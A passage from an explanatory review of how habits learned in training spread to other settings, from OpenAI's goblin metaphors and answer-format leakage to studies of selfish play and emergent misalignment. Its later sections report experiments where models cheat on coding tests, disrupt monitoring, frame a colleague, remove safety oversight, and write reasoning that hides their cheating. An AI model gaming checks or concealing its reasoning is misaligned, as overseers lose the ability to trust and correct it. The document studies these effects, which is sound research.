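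3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns to produce the tic still more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also revealed other tic words, namely "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Training a model on its own replies makes a tic more common only if something in the process favours the tic. Developers may keep only the highest-scoring replies, for example, or reuse Nerdy replies without the Nerdy prompt. If they instead fine-tune the model on a random sample of its replies, each with its original prompt, perfect imitation reproduces the existing rate.

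Given the factor of 78, even a small share of reused Nerdy replies could make goblin mentions much more common elsewhere. If a fraction f of the examples for ordinary prompts were Nerdy replies with the Nerdy prompt removed, and the model copied the rate in its data, mentions outside Nerdy would rise by a factor of 1 + 77f. A share of 1% would raise them by 77%, and a share of 10% would make them almost nine times as common. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't said how many rollouts it reused, how it chose them or which prompts it paired them with.

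The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says the feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. This is plausible, because OpenAI found the creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because OpenAI didn't report how much the model changed when fine-tuned on those examples.

A controlled experiment from outside the company suggests that the two routes could reinforce each other. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used SFT for their goblin experiments, so their results apply more directly to the second route than to the first. They had a model answer 10,000 varied user requests, mentioning a goblin in every reply, then fine-tuned small open models on those answers under different system prompts. When they trained only under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate under that line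 was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts, so the habit stayed mostly with the prompt used in training.

The result changed when the model had already learned the same habit with no system prompt. The rates below are averages over three persona prompts:

| Goblin training | Replies with a goblin, training persona | Replies with a goblin, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
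| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage had already brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, and the second stage, which used only a persona prompt, raised it to 68.0%. In log-odds, that rise is about two-thirds as large as the rise under the persona itself. If recycled data had already put goblins into the ordinary replies of OpenAI's models, later rewards under the Nerdy persona might likewise have spread more easily.

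The 0.4% could also be a large relative increase. If the untrained model mentioned goblins in one reply in ten thousand, 0.4% would be a fortyfold rise. A habit can look confined when measured in percentage points even if it has become many times more common elsewhere. This may explain part of the contrast with OpenAI's finding, as may the different training method and the far smaller models.

### The repairs and the rise in GPT-5.5

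OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Given how concentrated the mentions were in Nerdy, the total would fall by about 66% if its users moved to other personalities and saw goblin mentions at the usual rate there. The remaining third would stay because retiring a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

In the training itself, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out examples that contained creature words. The filter affects only the recycling route, while removing the reward affects both routes. Filtering by word catches only the tics that somebody has thought to list. OpenAI began with two words and had to add at least four more.

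These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on anyone selecting Nerdy. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward before the company removed it, so recycled data may not be the only cause.

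OpenAI employees noticed the goblin metaphors as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the tool's standing prompt. Willison (2026), a software developer, posted the wording the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It changes the model's output but not the model itself, and OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who prefer the metaphors.

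*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one user's quick test, which found few mentions of goblins. The user put several short questions to five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. Asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. The post takes this as evidence against a training artefact and leans towards explaining the goblins by a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

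The test is too small to support that conclusion. A model that mentions goblins in 5% of replies would produce none in ten tries about 60% of the time. Several of the questions also asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. This is the opposite of the trend in ordinary use, so choosing the word on request and using it unprompted in an explanation appear to be separate behaviours.

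In a personal blog post, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici lists what OpenAI left out, including absolute rates, confidence intervals, the distribution across kinds of task, and how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the SFT data and users who imitate the model. The last omission is the most serious for anyone who wants to prevent a repeat, because without that breakdown a developer can't tell whether to work on the reward or the data.

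Separating the two routes would take four otherwise identical training runs, one for each combination of with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without recycled rollouts in the SFT data. The run with the reward but no recycled rollouts would show how often goblin metaphors spread directly to ordinary prompts, and the run with recycled rollouts but no reward would show how often they spread through the SFT data. OpenAI published no control run without the reward, so how much each route contributed is unknown. It also removed the reward and filtered the data in the same repair, so a fall in goblin metaphors in later models wouldn't separate the two routes either.

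## How answer formats leak into replies that did not ask for them

OpenAI's Nerdy reward scored the manner of a reply. Rewards for correct answers also shape a reply's layout, because the checking program has to find the answer. The model can then use the same layout in replies where users don't want it.

### How a format reward works

A parser is a program that searches text for a fixed pattern. In mathematics training, the pattern is often a box around the answer, written with a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. It can also be a pair of tags around the answer, or a last line that begins with "Answer:". The parser copies out the answer, and other code compares it with the correct one.

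A format reward depends only on whether a reply follows a required pattern. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version, which is 1 if the format is right and 0 if it isn't. Its check also tested whether the answer was valid mathematical notation, but didn't compare it with the correct answer, so a wrong answer that passed both tests received the full reward.

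Developers can add a format reward to a reward for correct answers, but an accuracy reward trains the format even on its own. Suppose a model writes eight replies to an algebra problem and boxes four of them. Two of the boxed replies are right, and so are two of the unboxed ones. The parser finds only the boxed answers, so two replies earn 1 and six earn 0. With two successes in eight, the advantages are again about +1.73 and −0.58, and their averages are

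- boxed replies: (2 · 1.73 − 2 · 0.58) / 4 ≈ +0.58
- unboxed replies: −0.58

The update makes boxes more likely, even though they were no more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones. It also makes the two correct but unboxed replies less likely. Once every reply has a box, boxes no longer distinguish high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones, so training stops encouraging them but does nothing to reduce the habit.

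How far the habit spreads should depend partly on the training prompts. If each prompt ends with a request for a box, the model can learn to associate the box with the request, which corresponds to a strong context signal in the toy model. If the prompts contain only the problems, the main signal is that the text is about mathematics.

### Why models learn the format early

Xin and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in one run and only the format in another. Accuracy rose equally in both runs for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run had barely improved further by step 100.

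Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy rose 16.4 points with the correctness reward, from 36.6% to 53.0%, and 15.0 points with the format reward alone, to 51.6%. The format reward doesn't seem to have taught the model any new mathematics. On the benchmark MATH500, the model solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts both before and after format-only training, while its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 50.8% to 72.6%. A model with less mathematical training would probably have gained less from the format reward alone.

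Learning where to stop can have a similar effect. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Before training, the model answered the question and then went on to invent and answer more questions. The parser read only the last answer, which was right 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases, the first answer was right but the last was wrong. Accuracy after RLVR was 79%, so about two-thirds of the gain could have come from learning to stop.

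The model probably learns format first because the same few tokens work for every problem. Xin and colleagues used 128 problems per batch, and updates from all of them can push towards a boxed answer, while an update that improves the solution to one problem may do little for the next. The policy-gradient directions that favour a box probably have large inner products across mathematics problems. They may also have positive inner products with the directions that favour a box on other prompts, which would spread the habit to those prompts.

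### Boxes that nobody requested

Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, came across such a habit when their accuracy scores for Qwen3 fell far below the published ones. They tested four sizes of the model in the mode that skips a separate reasoning stage, with 16 attempts per problem. They asked for a box, gave no formatting instruction, or asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:". Accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows:

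| Model | Box requested | No instruction | "Answer:" line requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 78.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 78.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 52.8% |

When the prompt had no instruction, the parser still read only boxed answers and scored any other reply zero. The scores in that column therefore show that every model boxed its answer at least 78% of the time without being asked.

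In the last column, the parser searched for the "Answer:" line instead, and scores were between 20 and 42 points lower than when the prompt requested a box. Because this comparison changes both the instruction and the parser, Sang and colleagues counted the replies in which the new parser had missed a correct boxed answer. Across MATH-500 and two AIME tests, these made up 18.1% of replies from the 4-billion-parameter model but only 2.7% from the largest one. Counting them as correct raised the smaller model's overall accuracy from 35.6% to 53.7%, still well below its accuracy when asked for a box.

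Sang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the instruction itself, which seems to have made the models reason less well. The scoring may also have contributed, because the box parser accepted equivalent forms of an answer while the other parser required an exact match. So for the larger models, the habit of boxing directly explains only a small part of the fall.

When a user gives no formatting instructions, a box around the answer to a mathematics problem may be a default that the developer wanted, because it makes the answer easy to find. The boxes that persisted when the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line are better evidence of format leakage, since a sensible default gives way to an explicit request. It would be even clearer evidence if a model boxed the name of a dish in a reply about dinner, or used its training template to answer a question that asked for a free-form choice.

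Sang and colleagues tested only mathematics and didn't compare the models before and after reinforcement learning. Their results show that Qwen3 has the habit, but not whether it came from SFT, reinforcement learning or both.

### Spanish and capitals after supervised fine-tuning

The widest spread of a surface habit comes from a supervised fine-tuning experiment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K questions with correct solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. They then gave the model 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and it carried both habits over to its replies.

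Tan and colleagues show the rates for this experiment only in a chart, but they give figures for a variant in which half the solutions were in Spanish and half in French. Although every training example was a mathematics problem, the fine-tuned model answered the UltraChat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, with almost no replies in English.

When the Spanish-and-capitals experiment was repeated with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 4% of replies showed only one of the two habits under one neutral system prompt, and 2% did under another prompt. The model had therefore learned the habits almost as a unit. Nothing in the training data taught it to separate them or to confine them to mathematics. The experiments mainly tested inoculation prompting, which limits such spread by asking for the unwanted habit during training.

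Tan and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their result is only a weak guide to it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 presumably almost never answered English questions in Spanish in capital letters, so a reward for such replies would have had little or nothing to reinforce. The experiment does show how far a surface habit can spread once a model has acquired it.

### Lists, bold text and emojis in chat

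In ordinary chat no parser checks the layout, but a reward model can still favour one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured this by taking replies with a given feature, such as bold text, and removing only that feature. They then had several reward models and other automatic judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would choose the version with the feature 50% of the time. Four of their seven judges gave these results:

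| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Six of the seven judges strongly preferred bold text. They differed on emojis, and FsfairX chose the version without them 85% of the time. Reward models therefore don't all push chat towards the same style.

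A small amount of data is enough to make a reward model prefer bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed all replies with either format. It chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. Adding comparisons that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the rate for bold text to 88.0%. The same amount of data favouring lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

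They then used their reward models to train language models based on Llama-3-8B. The methods included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. DPO made bold text and lists more common even with the reward model that only slightly favoured bold text. With a strongly biased reward model, PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new replies from the model being trained both increased bold text and lists more than a single round of DPO did. These two methods keep sampling from the model as it changes, so each increase in bold text can earn more reward.

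PPO is full reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show a layout moving from one kind of task to another, because the reward and the tests both covered general chat prompts. Some of the change may be welcome, since lists may make some replies easier to read. In a set of votes by human users, 38.8% of the preferred replies contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. The reward becomes a problem when it favours layout over substance, and Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the reply with the worse content.

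Trying to remove the bias by deleting every comparison with bold text or lists took out 57% of the data and produced a reward model that was worse at judging quality. A better method trained the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and format, with a penalty if the quality score correlated with the amount of bold text or the number of list items. Using the quality score alone, the model chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test.

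### Reasoning text that the reward does not constrain

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An accuracy reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to a correct one. Sullivan and Koller use the term language drift for the unusual and sometimes unreadable text that can result. An early case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning switched between English and Chinese. Penalizing the switching made the text more readable but lowered performance.

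They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P ‖ π)]

Here P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and the average is over prompts. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR, because the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language while the reward stays the same or rises. Drift under SFT is limited, because a model that fits its examples must stay near them. These results describe how much drift each method permits, not how much a typical training run will produce. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RL's razor suggests a typical RLVR run might stay close to the original model.

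They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning in exchange for better performance. The proof is weaker support for this than it appears, because the definition counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and a model writes reasoning with exactly the same distribution as theirs but gives a wrong answer only 1% of the time. Its drift is

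0.7 · ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.01) ≈ 0.78

When 0.01% of answers are wrong, the drift is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning text has not changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if faulty reasoning leads to a right answer, its words must have changed meaning. That would be a problem for anyone who monitors the reasoning, but it is different from the text becoming unreadable.

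Their experiments are more informative about the text itself. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five runs of RLVR and five of SFT for each. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the trained model's answer. For Llama and Gemma, these models were worse at guessing from the RLVR models' reasoning than from the SFT models'. The gap remained between versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no gap for Qwen.

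Sullivan and Koller think the difference comes from how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn when to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma started at 2% and 1% accuracy and had to find new ways to reason. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one model with two others, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The guessing test would also give a lower score to a model that wrote plain English but reached its result later in the text.

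Drift of this kind occurs on the rewarded task. It becomes format leakage if the reasoning appears in replies to users who should see only the answer. Giga's *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026) describes such a case in customer-service assistants. Giga ran GLM-5.2 with its reasoning mode off to save time. In about 1% of conversations, the assistant still told customers what they were asking, which rule applied and what it planned to do next. GPT-5.2, which Giga had used before, did this in about 0.03% of conversations.

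When Giga replayed one such turn 40 times, the reasoning leaked 26 times, so in some situations leaking was the model's usual behaviour. Telling the model never to narrate its reasoning made little difference. But when Giga turned reasoning mode on in conversations prone to leaks, the model kept its reasoning out of the reply in all 36 attempts, compared with 14 of 29 with the mode off. With the mode off, the model apparently still reasoned but could only write its reasoning in the reply.

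Giga suspects that GLM-5.2's post-training consisted mostly of examples with reasoning mode on. That would be consistent with a habit spreading from reasoning mode into replies with reasoning off, but Giga did not train the model and had no control run. The habit could come from reinforcement learning or from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text.

### Openings that moved from one rewarded task to another

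Most of this evidence reveals little about whether reinforcement learning on one task can make a model use the same layout on a different task. Tan and colleagues used SFT, Zhang and colleagues rewarded and tested general chat, Sullivan and Koller tested the task they had rewarded, and Sang and colleagues and Giga studied finished models. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They used RLVR to train one copy of each of two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics and another copy of each on following instructions. The instruction rewards came from programs that checked explicit constraints on the reply, such as its length, format or required words.

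Before training on instructions, the models usually started mathematics problems by working through them step by step. As training went on, they increasingly gave an answer first, and "Answer" became the most likely first word. Nobody had rewarded this opening on mathematics problems. The models also became worse at finding solutions, and were less likely to get an AIME problem right even once in 32 attempts.

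The change was concentrated at the start of the reply. On AIME problems, the shift in token probabilities was about 10 to 107 times as large at the first token as in the middle of the reply, depending on the model and the training. At the positions that changed most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the original model's top three. RLVR therefore mostly reranked options the model already had. Meng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mathematics training, though the two papers share an author.

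The word "Answer" was a partial exception. The token that instruction training made the most likely opening to AIME problems had typically ranked about 15th in one original model and 18th in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. Even an opening with a probability of 0.4% will occasionally appear in thousands of rollouts, so rewarding it can make it dominant.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the opening itself made the instruction-trained models worse at mathematics by forcing them to begin as the original models would have. Both then solved more AIME and MATH-500 problems within 32 attempts, so the training had not erased all of the ability they appeared to have lost. When the original models were forced to start with a direct answer, Qwen3 did worse, but Qwen2.5-Math did no worse and sometimes improved.

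Mathematics training also affected how well the models followed instructions. On IFEval, which checks constraints of this kind, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Math, the average rose by 7.9 points and the share fell by 11.4. The two measures can diverge like this if a model's results on each prompt become more consistent. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of two prompts, and training makes it always succeed on one and always fail on the other. Its average stays at 50%, but the share of prompts it can solve at all falls from 100% to 50%.

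Wei and colleagues took a model already trained on instructions and trained it for 20 steps with a reward for mathematics. Its accuracy improved, but its old step-by-step openings did not recover. Meanwhile, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, which left GRPO with little training signal.

Teaching the model in advance to open its answers step by step only delayed its shift to answering directly. The experimenters first prepared four versions of a model with supervised fine-tuning on 50 correct mathematics replies, and two of the versions saw only step-by-step openings. After 70 steps of instruction training, the version of these two with less fine-tuning began 3.3% of its AIME answers directly. By step 100, all four versions began every AIME answer directly.

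A KL penalty produced the trade-off that the toy model predicts. In models trained on mathematics first, a weak penalty during the instruction stage only delayed the loss of mathematical accuracy. The strongest penalty largely prevented the loss but also gave the smallest gains in following instructions. Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, and the exact figures could change with another random seed, so the agreement between two models on the new openings is better evidence than any single figure.

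## Reward for selfish play or cheating, and conduct in other settings

Wei and colleagues saw a habit of layout, putting the answer first, spread from instruction tasks to mathematics. A reward can also favour conduct such as taking more than one's share or cheating on a task. If such conduct spreads in the same way, a model trained to win one game or pass one set of tests might become less considerate or less honest in unrelated situations.

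### Selfish play in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the iterated game the same players meet again and again, so each can respond to what the other did before. The value of defecting then depends on the opponent. Over ten rounds, a player would earn:

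| Player's strategy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent copies the player's last move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |

Game theorists call the copying strategy, which starts by cooperating, tit-for-tat.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's own payoff in the iterated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which is simply good play if the opponent goes on cooperating. They then gave it tests that had played no part in the training:

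- The Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much to share with another who has no say. In the version that *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes, the model has 100 points to divide and its partner starts with none.
- Social Value Orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's gains compared with their own, usually based on choices between ways of dividing points or money.
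- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with statements about their own greatness and about their rivals.

Compared with the same model before training, the trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

A change in the Dictator Game alone would be weak evidence of a change in character. A model that has learned to maximise its points will keep all 100, and the two games are similar enough for that habit to carry over. The questionnaire has no points, so a change in the answers is harder to explain as a tactic for games. But agreeing with a boastful statement is very different from treating a user badly, and none of the tests involved an ordinary request for help.

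The trained model differs from the untrained one, but the reward for selfish play may not be the cause, since even neutral training data can shift a model's traits. A more informative experiment would train a second copy for just as long against a tit-for-tat opponent, where cooperation earns more reward. If that copy became no more selfish, the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner would be the likely cause of the first copy's increased selfishness.

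Training on this game doesn't have to produce selfish play. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently failed to produce agents that cooperated and also resisted exploitation. Agents trained this way could exploit even leading commercial models. But agents trained with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes account of how the other agent learns, learned to play tit-for-tat. The results cover only play within such games, so they don't show whether cooperative habits would have spread to other settings.

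### Emergent misalignment began with supervised fine-tuning

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more alarming kind of spread, which the researchers had named emergent misalignment in a 2025 preprint. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that humans should be enslaved.

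Emergent misalignment doesn't occur in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across runs with different random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier could avoid it. If a training run produces no emergent misalignment, the model may be resistant or the training may have stopped too soon.

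### Rewarding bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning could have the same effect. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini on code, health, law and car maintenance, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. They then asked the models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

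The models trained to give inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training continued. They also became less coherent, so the experimenters reported the last version of each model that stayed within set limits on incoherence. Many of these versions still showed significant misalignment.

This could have turned out differently, because a reward contains far less information than an example. SFT on thousands of bad answers gives the model complete texts to imitate, and it may pick up their tone as well as their content, whereas a reward is only one number per reply. Wang and colleagues think that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

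The starting model mattered more in reinforcement learning than in SFT. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, whereas safety training made little difference in the SFT experiments on GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the o3-mini version without safety training already wrote malicious replies occasionally, so there were more of them for the reward to strengthen.

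Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after SFT on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. One feature, which they named the toxic persona feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

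"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character along with its other habits. This resembles the mixture of conditional policies, where rewarding a policy for one behaviour also strengthens its other behaviours. The evidence from the features comes from supervised fine-tuning, but the models trained with reinforcement learning offer some support. In their written reasoning, the o3-mini models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes referred to themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

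Few developers would deliberately reward bad advice, but a grader that doesn't detect cheating can reward bad conduct by accident. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming task. One copy was trained with a grader that didn't detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other was trained with a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

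Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions. But during training, the cheating copy became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, while the other copy became less likely to do so. The cheating copy was also more likely than the other copy to remove safety oversight when that helped it reach a goal, though it did not invent more facts about events after its training data ended. Because the two runs differed mainly in the grader, these results are good evidence that rewarding cheating changed conduct elsewhere. They also show that a model can score zero on a standard test of misalignment and still have become more deceptive.

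### Three experiments on models that learned to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Two later teams described that experiment and ran similar ones on open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Yudelson and Ivanov wrote *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) about work they did on a research fellowship.

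According to these later accounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that were open to three known exploits. Claude models reportedly had great difficulty finding the exploits unaided, so the experimenters described them in the prompt or first fine-tuned the model on invented articles and papers that mentioned them. The models learned to cheat and then became misaligned on every evaluation in the study, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Fine-tuning on the documents did not make a model misaligned before reinforcement learning began.

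Golechha and colleagues tried to repeat this with software and models that anyone can inspect. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The tasks were competition programming problems, filtered to keep those the models could seldom solve honestly, and the same three exploits were available. In the prompted version, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt mentioned no exploits.

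In the prompted version, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In the document version, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. The table shows how often Olmo models that learned to cheat without a KL penalty gave misaligned answers. "Monitoring" tests whether a model disrupts a system that oversees it, and "colleague" tests whether it frames a co-worker.

| Model and source of knowledge | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Monitoring | Colleague | Overall score |
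|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

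These results are uneven, which the overall score doesn't show. In the first document run of Olmo 7B, the colleague test alone accounts for 84% of the overall score. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests because they didn't work well on open models. But the overall scores equal the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, so the dropped tests apparently still count as zero. A plain average of the four tests would be 19.3% for that run instead of 12.8%.

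Part of the misalignment may not come from cheating. The experimenters trained control runs with the exploits disabled, and in the document version Olmo 7B's control also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the increase in its run with exploits less certain. The increase in Olmo 32B was statistically significant. But the documents had already raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, contrary to what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. In the prompted version, the control run had a KL penalty of 0.02, so it differed from the runs without a penalty in both the penalty and the availability of exploits.

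For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also used SFT to train Olmo 32B on insecure code, the kind of training that first revealed emergent misalignment. This raised the model's overall score by only about 4 percentage points. Learned cheating and training on insecure code therefore both had small effects in this model.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a large and varied collection of coding tasks with flawed scoring. Both models found ways to cheat without being given documents or hints. The researchers designed one group of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. Both models still found one that did, but it didn't become their main way of cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote phrases such as "let's cheat" in its reasoning when planning an exploit, which Kimi never did.

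Both models also attempted to cheat more often than their untrained versions on several tests outside the training set, including a chess game against a strong program. In one new task, where the model could gain time by taking more processors than it was allowed, it cheated more as training on the other tasks continued, and found exploits that the experimenters hadn't foreseen.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond this. Misalignment rates were around 1% on Betley and colleagues' questions and close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions.

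| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Knowledge of exploits before training | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | None supplied |
| Tasks | Production coding tasks | Competition programming | Varied coding tasks |
| Exploits | Three | The same three | Many, not all easy to memorise |
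| KL penalty | Unclear | None in some runs, 0.005 to 0.1 in others | None |
| Tests of misalignment | Six | Four of the six, with a stricter judge | All six, and several others |
| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

The results of the two open studies differ less than they appear to in the table. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model tested in both, and its misalignment hardly increased in Golechha and colleagues' prompted runs. Its misalignment score fell when they accidentally combined documents and prompts. Most of the misalignment in their study came from Olmo, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't test.

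Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain Yudelson and Ivanov's very low rates. Golechha and colleagues had made the judge stricter because the original counted gibberish and evasive answers from open models as misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't use the stricter judge, so any errors of this kind would have raised their rates.

### The KL penalty and reasoning that hides the cheating

Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty of 0.02, which discourages a model from drifting far from where it started, did not stop their models from learning to cheat, but it changed what the models wrote beforehand. Without the penalty, Olmo 32B usually reasoned about the exploit and then used it. With the penalty, its reasoning looked like an honest attempt at the problem, but the final code still cheated. They call such reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match the output, and developers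 who look for cheating by reading the reasoning would miss it.

The same team at UK AISI repeated the comparison in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Olmo 32B showed the same pattern with three random seeds. Qwen2.5-32B, with one seed, reasoned unfaithfully about 70% of the time without the KL penalty and nearly 100% with it.

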